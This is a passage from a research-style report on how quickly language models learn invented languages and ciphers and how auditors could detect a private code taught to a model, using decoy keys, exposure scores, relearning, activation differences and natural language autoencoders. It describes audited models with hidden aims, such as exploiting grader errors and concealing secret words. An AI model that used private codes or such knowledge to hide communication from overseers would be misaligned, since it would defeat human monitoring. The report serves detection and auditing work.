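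The larger model had more of a head start on the a posteriori languages. Before training, the 9B model averaged 33.0 when writing them and the 2B model averaged 21.2. After about a million tokens of training, the averages were 57.2 and 53.7. The larger model probably recognised more of the borrowed vocabulary at first, and training taught the smaller model most of what it lacked.

Size did little to shorten the early plateau. After 16,384 tokens, all three models still scored below 12 when writing Quenya or Klingon. All three had received the same small number of updates by then, and the number of updates may matter more than size at this stage.

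The 9B model needed more than half as much data as the 2B model, but under the Python law it would have needed only about a twentieth. The comparison is rough because the law concerns loss rather than translation scores, and the researchers trained only small adapters. Still, the difference is large enough to make the Python constants a poor guide to how much data a model needs to learn an invented language.

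Each result comes from a single run, and some of the variation is noise. The researchers also trained OLMo-2 13B. Its score for reading Klingon fell from 37.9 to 26.3 when the training data doubled from 262,144 tokens, although its score for writing Klingon rose. OLMo-2 needed somewhat more tokens than Qwen's 9B model to reach a score of 40 for writing Quenya, and somewhat fewer for writing Klingon. The two models' tokenizers split text differently, so these token counts aren't directly comparable.

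The languages are also public, so a larger model may remember more scraps of Quenya, which could speed up its learning without raising its initial score. The Kotava experiment doesn't settle this because it used only the 9B model.

### One number for a whole learning curve

The amount of data needed to reach a score of 40 captures only one point on the curve. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, proposed a measure that uses the whole curve. They rescale the scores so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is the best it could be expected to reach, then average the rescaled scores over all amounts of data up to 5,000 examples. In practice, they space the amounts logarithmically. A result near 1 means that the model needed few examples.

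This measure was designed to compare tasks for one model, and it can mislead when comparing models of different sizes. For the Interlingua writing scores that Jeong and colleagues published, where 100 is the best possible score, the same kind of average is 0.12 for the 9B model and 0.32 for the 2B model. This makes the smaller model look almost three times as efficient, even though it scored lower at every checkpoint. It gained more only because it started lower, at 30.7 instead of 58.3. Comparisons of model size should therefore also report the original curves.

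Je and Raffel fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks and found that some needed only 50 examples to get close to their best score, while others barely improved until they had many more. The score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of how many examples a task needed. Whether different examples pushed the model's weights in similar directions was a better predictor. Using 32 labelled examples that the model was unsure about, they predicted their efficiency measure with an average error of 0.086. The method could make it much easier to estimate how much data a code needs, but they didn't try it on codes, and it has to be calibrated separately for each kind of model.

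### Larger models and newer models

Newer models usually differ from older ones in training data and methods as well as size. In the digit-string experiment, Llama-2-7B learned much better from prompts than the newer and slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining can affect how well a model handles the same tokens.

Reasoning can matter even more. GPT-5.4 got far better at rare programming languages when it could work as an agent, with no change in size. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented number names, but it is both newer and from a larger line of models. Companies often keep the sizes of their strongest models secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of such an improvement is due to size.

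Jeong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by turning reasoning off and comparing models from one family. Reasoning was off, so their results don't show how size affects a model that can reason about a code before it answers.

The Pythia models are a cleaner comparison because their developers trained every size on the same data. With up to 32 strings of digits in the prompt, the 6.9B model did best, followed by the 1B model and then the 2.8B one. All three scored close to chance, so the order may mean little.

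## How a tester could tell that a model has learned a code

Suppose a tester receives a model and suspects that someone has taught it a private code. Evidence could turn up in four places:

| Place | What the teaching might leave there |
|---|---|
| Training data | Coded text, sentence pairs, a dictionary or exercises |
| Prompt records | The same kinds of material, in prompts or in files that the model opened |
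| Behaviour | Better results with this code than with similar ones |
| Weights | The changes that store the code |

Testers outside the company that built the model often have access only to its behaviour.

### Training data

Qwen3.5-9B needed about 3,300 sentence pairs to reach a score of 40 at writing Quenya. If those pairs were scattered among a million fine-tuning examples, a tester would have to read about 900 random examples for a 95% chance of seeing one of them. The number of examples needed for a letter substitution is unknown. If 100 were enough, the tester would have to read about 30,000.

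Software can check the whole collection. Letter-substituted text is easy to flag because it splits into many tokens, and an ordinary language model assigns a very low probability to a codebook's strings of unrelated words. An invented language is harder to flag because large collections contain many real languages that an ordinary model also predicts badly.

Knowing which part of the training data to search helps a tester. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested auditing agents, which are language models that investigate another model. The agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the software that grades AI answers during training. The model had learned about these errors from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, which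 researchers had added to its pretraining data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the documents almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they treated the later stages of training as the likely source and mostly searched there.

A tester who finds coded text in the training data knows that the model had something to learn from, but the model may have learned very little, as Qwen did from its first 600 Klingon pairs.

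### Prompt records

In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the only lasting evidence of it is in the records. The teaching material can be as short as one 35-letter sentence, but it must be in the prompt whenever the model uses the code, so a tester with complete records can read it there. An agent's records must include its saved files, because an agent can store a word list or a decoding program and open it in a different conversation weeks later.

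Some models can decipher a code without any teaching material. GPT-6 Astra deciphered the 1809 letter from an image, so a capable model's fluency in a code doesn't prove that anyone trained it on that code.

### Ruling out decipherment

A behavioural test should therefore start with an empty prompt and no saved files or tools. The tester can also ask for an immediate answer, which gives the model less chance to break the code. This precaution is becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

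Testers can use short messages to distinguish a model that has learned a letter substitution from one that deciphers it during the test. Ten letters are far too few to solve a substitution, so a model that correctly reads many ten-letter messages, each in a separate conversation, is probably not deciphering them. It could still guess predictable messages, so the safest plaintext is a string of random letters. Nobody can recover random letters from ciphertext alone, whatever its length, and a model without the key would get about one letter in 26 right. For an invented language, the tester could use grammatical but unlikely sentences, such as "The piano sold nine hovercrafts."

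Failing such a test is weaker evidence than passing it. A model that learned a code from ordinary sentences may do badly on random letters, just as the phrasebook model couldn't complete its own rules. A tester should test reading, writing and single entries separately.

### When the tester has the key

A tester who has the suspected key can compare it with decoys, which are random keys from the same family. In the letter substitution at the start of this report, "human" becomes "wnzqe". Under one decoy it might become "tbkxo". The tester encodes the same 50 sentences with the suspected key and with each decoy, and records how much probability the model gives to the correct plaintext. If the model has learned the suspected key, it should do better with that key than with the decoys. General skill at ciphers or at guessing English should help about equally with all the keys.

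Decoys help a tester distinguish knowledge of one key from skill with the whole family of codes. The random control in the coded-review experiment can't do this because it has no key.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a way to turn this comparison into a number in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They wanted to know whether language models had memorised secrets from their training data, such as credit card numbers. They planted random numbers in the training text, then ranked each planted number against the other possible ones by the probability that the model gave it. They defined exposure as

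log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one).

With 1,023 decoys and the true key, there are 1,024 candidates. If the true key ranks first, its exposure is log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 1 = 10 − 0 = 10 bits. These are the results for some other ranks:

| Rank of the true key | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high or higher by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9 bits | 0.2% |
| 32 | 5 bits | 3.1% |
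| 512 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 1,024 | 0 bits | 100% |

A model that has not learned the key has an average exposure of about 1.4 bits, so small positive values are weak evidence of learning. A tester who checks many suspected keys also has to allow for false positives. With 50 wrong keys, each tested against its own decoys, there is about a 5% chance that at least one ranks first.

A test with 1,024 candidate keys can measure at most 10 bits, however well the model knows the true key. A score of 10 bits also doesn't mean that the model knows 10 of the key's 88 bits. A model that had learned only the codes for *e*, *t* and *a* would probably still rank the true key first, because a random decoy has only a 1 in 15,600 chance of having all three right. To find out how much of the key the model knows, the tester has to check each letter.

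The true key may also rank first for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning. Atbash would score well against random letter keys because it appears in pretraining data. Another key might happen to produce fragments that the tokenizer handles well. A tester could detect both problems by running the same test on the original model, before the suspected fine-tuning. If the true key ranks first there too, the fine-tuning isn't the explanation.

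Decoys are harder to make for an invented language. A tester can shuffle the dictionary, so that the Kotava word for "free" now means "equal", and keep the spelling and grammar the same. This tests whether the model knows what the words mean. To test its knowledge of the grammar, the tester would need decoys with different rules, and those rules might be easier or harder than the real ones.

If the model may have trained on coded text without translations, the tester should also rank keys by the probability the model assigns to the coded text. Ranking them only by the probability of the English translation could miss what the model has learned.

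### Planted text and relearning

Someone who writes teaching material for a private language can include a test in it. Suppose the grammar book contains the line "The reference number of this grammar is 4071." If a model later ranks 4071 first among all 10,000 four-digit numbers, the exposure is 13.3 bits, and the model very probably trained on the book or on something that copied the line. It may still not have learned the language. A model that ranks the number low could also have learned the grammar and forgotten a number that it saw once.

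A tester who can fine-tune the suspect model can also measure how fast it learns the code. Hermann Ebbinghaus studied memory this way in the nineteenth century, by timing how much faster he relearned lists of nonsense syllables. The tester trains one copy of the model on the true code and other copies on decoy codes. If the model needs 50,000 tokens to reach a given score on the true code and about 350,000 on each decoy, it has probably been trained on the true code before.

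In a stricter version, the tester would teach the model half of a random codebook and test it on the other half. The first half contains almost no information about the second, so a clear improvement on the second half must come from something the model already knew. With a letter substitution, the tester could teach 13 letters and test the remaining 13. A model that had never seen the code could only rule out the 13 code letters it had been taught, so it would get about one in 13 right.

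The test is practical for small models. Jeong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on eight languages in about seven hours, or just under an hour per language. At that rate, 20 runs would take about 18 hours on the same chip. The true code would have a 5% chance of ranking ahead of all 19 decoys by luck.

Relearning could be a useful test because a model may hold knowledge it doesn't show. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous material and found that most of the training methods appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. But their evidence comes from individual neurons, not from how fast the models relearned the material.

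The test would fail for a model trained on thousands of keys, because the model would learn the true code and the decoys equally fast. The tester would find out that the model had learned the family of codes, but not whether it had learned this key.

### When the tester doesn't have the key

A letter substitution has 26! possible keys, so a tester can't try them all. A tester who doesn't know which family of codes the model learned can't even list the possible keys. The search gets much easier if the model ever writes in the code, because a few lines of ciphertext may be enough to solve a simple substitution. Otherwise, the tester can look at what training changed inside the model.

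Comparing the weights directly gives millions or billions of small differences that nobody can read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations instead. These are the lists of numbers that make up a model's internal state at each layer. The researchers ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

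δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

at the middle layer. They then turned δ into words with the Logit Lens and with a similar tool, Patchscope. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and records which token the model predicts next. The researchers also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday questions, which pushed its answers towards the subject of its training.

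One of the researchers' models had been trained only on lists of numbers generated by another model with a preference for cats, and it acquired the same preference. Patchscope's top results for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began offering a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

Minder and colleagues think that text about something else can reveal the training because the models overfit. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time, even when the text is about tax. In support of this, removing the δ component made three fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

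### How well the auditing agent did

To see whether these traces help a tester, the researchers gave them to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty of the models had learned a false fact, such as wrong baking advice, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word, and one was the model that had learned to favor cats. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the agent had roughly identified the subject, and higher grades required details.

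| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the traces | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did much better with the traces and no questions than with 50 questions and no traces. It did about as well when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the version from before any chat training, so a tester may not need the exact model that the fine-tuning started from.

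All 33 models had something to find, so the table doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. An agent that has to describe a hidden objective may well describe one in a model that has none.

Broader training left much weaker traces. Chat tuning, which teaches a model to hold conversations on many subjects, left little or nothing that the method could read. Models trained on food, medical or satellite images fell in between. The traces were also weaker when the training data included unrelated text. When there was as much unrelated text as text about the false fact, the agent's average grade was never above 2. Finding no traces is therefore weak evidence that a model with varied training hasn't learned a code.

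### The code or only its subject

None of the 33 models had learned a private code, so we can only infer whether the method would reveal one. Training a model only to translate one language is about as narrow as fine-tuning gets, so the method would probably reveal something, but it is unclear what.

The traces reflect whatever the training examples have in common. Part of the Quenya and Klingon text comes from Minecraft, so an agent examining those models might correctly report that they had trained on text about a video game but miss the language. The cat-loving model provides similar evidence, though it is only one model. Its traces revealed its love of cats even though its training data was all numbers.

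The examples also share the code itself. Patchscope might produce fragments of Klingon, and adding δ might make the model write in the code. If the code is a letter substitution, this output could give the tester enough ciphertext to work out the key. But the published method may discard this evidence, because Minder and colleagues had a language model choose how strongly to apply δ and told it to prefer settings that produced coherent words and sentences. A string such as "wnzqe mtreoh" would probably fail that check. A tester looking for codes should keep the incoherent output too.

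A tester could also train a second copy of the model on the same text in plain English. Both copies should show traces of the text's subject, so anything that appears only in the copy trained on the coded text is more likely to come from the code.

Shone and Dunlap compared the original and fine-tuned models one neuron at a time. A neuron is a small unit that becomes active for certain inputs and adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal state. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, some of which appeared only in response to a trigger. Their evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses what neurons already did. If so, a private language might show up as more activity in neurons that already deal with translation or foreign words. That would hint at the kind of skill the model had learned but wouldn't reveal the language's dictionary.

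### Putting internal activity into words

Some newer tools describe activations in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation, h, and writes a short text about it. The second copy reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error

‖h − ĥ‖²,

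where ĥ is the rebuilt version. The text has to carry enough information to recover most of the activation. The researchers call this pair a natural language autoencoder. Their versions recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

A tester who has found a coded message but not its key could give the message to the suspect model and read the descriptions. If the message is "Qff wnzqe mtreoh qvt mjve" and the descriptions mention human beings and freedom, the model is decoding it. Jeong and colleagues used a lexical alignment score to look for similar links between words and meanings, but that score requires a dictionary.

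*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains critics' objection that such a tool may just reconstruct the nearby text without reflecting what the model has understood. This objection is weaker for a code, because reconstructing the text would give "Qff wnzqe" again, not its English meaning. The model could still have deciphered a long message while reading it, without having learned the code beforehand, so the tester should use short messages and compare them with decoys if possible.

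The same study tested whether a tool trained on an original model also works on fine-tuned copies, which would save a tester from having to train a new one. Each of 12 copies had learned to hint at a secret word, "moon", "ship" or "snow", without writing it. The tool's descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. But "moon" is an ordinary word that the original model had already learned. A tool trained on the original model may be less able to describe a meaning attached to "wnzqe" during fine-tuning.

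These tools have helped trace a language problem to its source. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

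The tools also worked in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, even though the tool used there had never trained on the documents about the Oxford study. Agents that could read its descriptions and talk to the model worked out that the model was exploiting known grading errors. The tool began as a copy of the model under investigation, which gave it a head start. When a tool read a later layer, its descriptions included some of the individual errors but not the general idea behind them.

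### How far to trust the descriptions

The descriptions contain many false claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that further training didn't make these less common. For a text about Korean history, the tool correctly identified the subject but named a historical source the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. A code's key consists entirely of details, so a tester might trust repeated mentions of a cipher but shouldn't trust a single claim that *q* stands for *a*.

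*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the tools on tasks that resemble audits. In one, Qwen3-8B had to guess the native language of the writers of English essays. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the essay. The activations evidently contained information about the writer's language that Qwen didn't use when it answered from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essays alone, so descriptions may add less for a stronger model.

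Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by briefly rewarding the tool for true ones. Longer ordinary training didn't always help. The tool got better at rebuilding activations but worse at revealing the period in which a book was written. This training didn't encourage it to mention the period when other information was more useful for rebuilding activations.

Describing every token of a long text takes too much computation, so the researchers also tried averaging the activations over many tokens. This helped when the information was present throughout a passage and hurt when it appeared in only one place. Averaging should therefore preserve the information that a whole paragraph is in cipher, but it might lose the meaning of a single coded word.

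The Jacobian lens, a tool that needs less compute, lists concepts from the model's middle layers instead of writing sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they call the result preliminary. If a code takes several steps to decode, such a tool might show the half-decoded text, but they didn't test it on codes.

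A tester could also train a model to explain its own workings. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), models learned to do this from tens of thousands of examples. A model generally explained its own workings better than a different model did, even a more capable one. If that holds for codes, the best interpreter of a suspect model's activations may be a copy of that model.

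Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but in December 2026 Lindsey judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A tester should treat a description from these tools as a lead to check by other means, for example by deciphering a message or running a decoy test on a suspected key.

### Detection and the number of examples

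None of these studies measured how often a test detects a private code as the number of training examples grows. Minder and colleagues came closest, training Qwen3 1.7B on smaller and smaller sets of documents about two false facts. As the sets shrank, both the traces and the model's belief in the facts became weaker. This suggests that training may be harder to detect when it teaches a model less, but that may not be true of a code.

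The standard training set for a false fact had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. The longest invented-language runs used about a million counted tokens, or at least two million including the text to translate. A model can therefore learn to write passable Quenya from much less data than was used for most of the results in the agent's table.

Researchers could check how well tests detect a learned code by training copies of one model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a random code, mixed with ordinary text, and running the same tests on each copy. To measure how often the tests raise false alarms, they would also need comparison models that had learned the same facts in plain English. Even if a test raised no false alarms, they would need at least 59 of these comparison models to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 5%.
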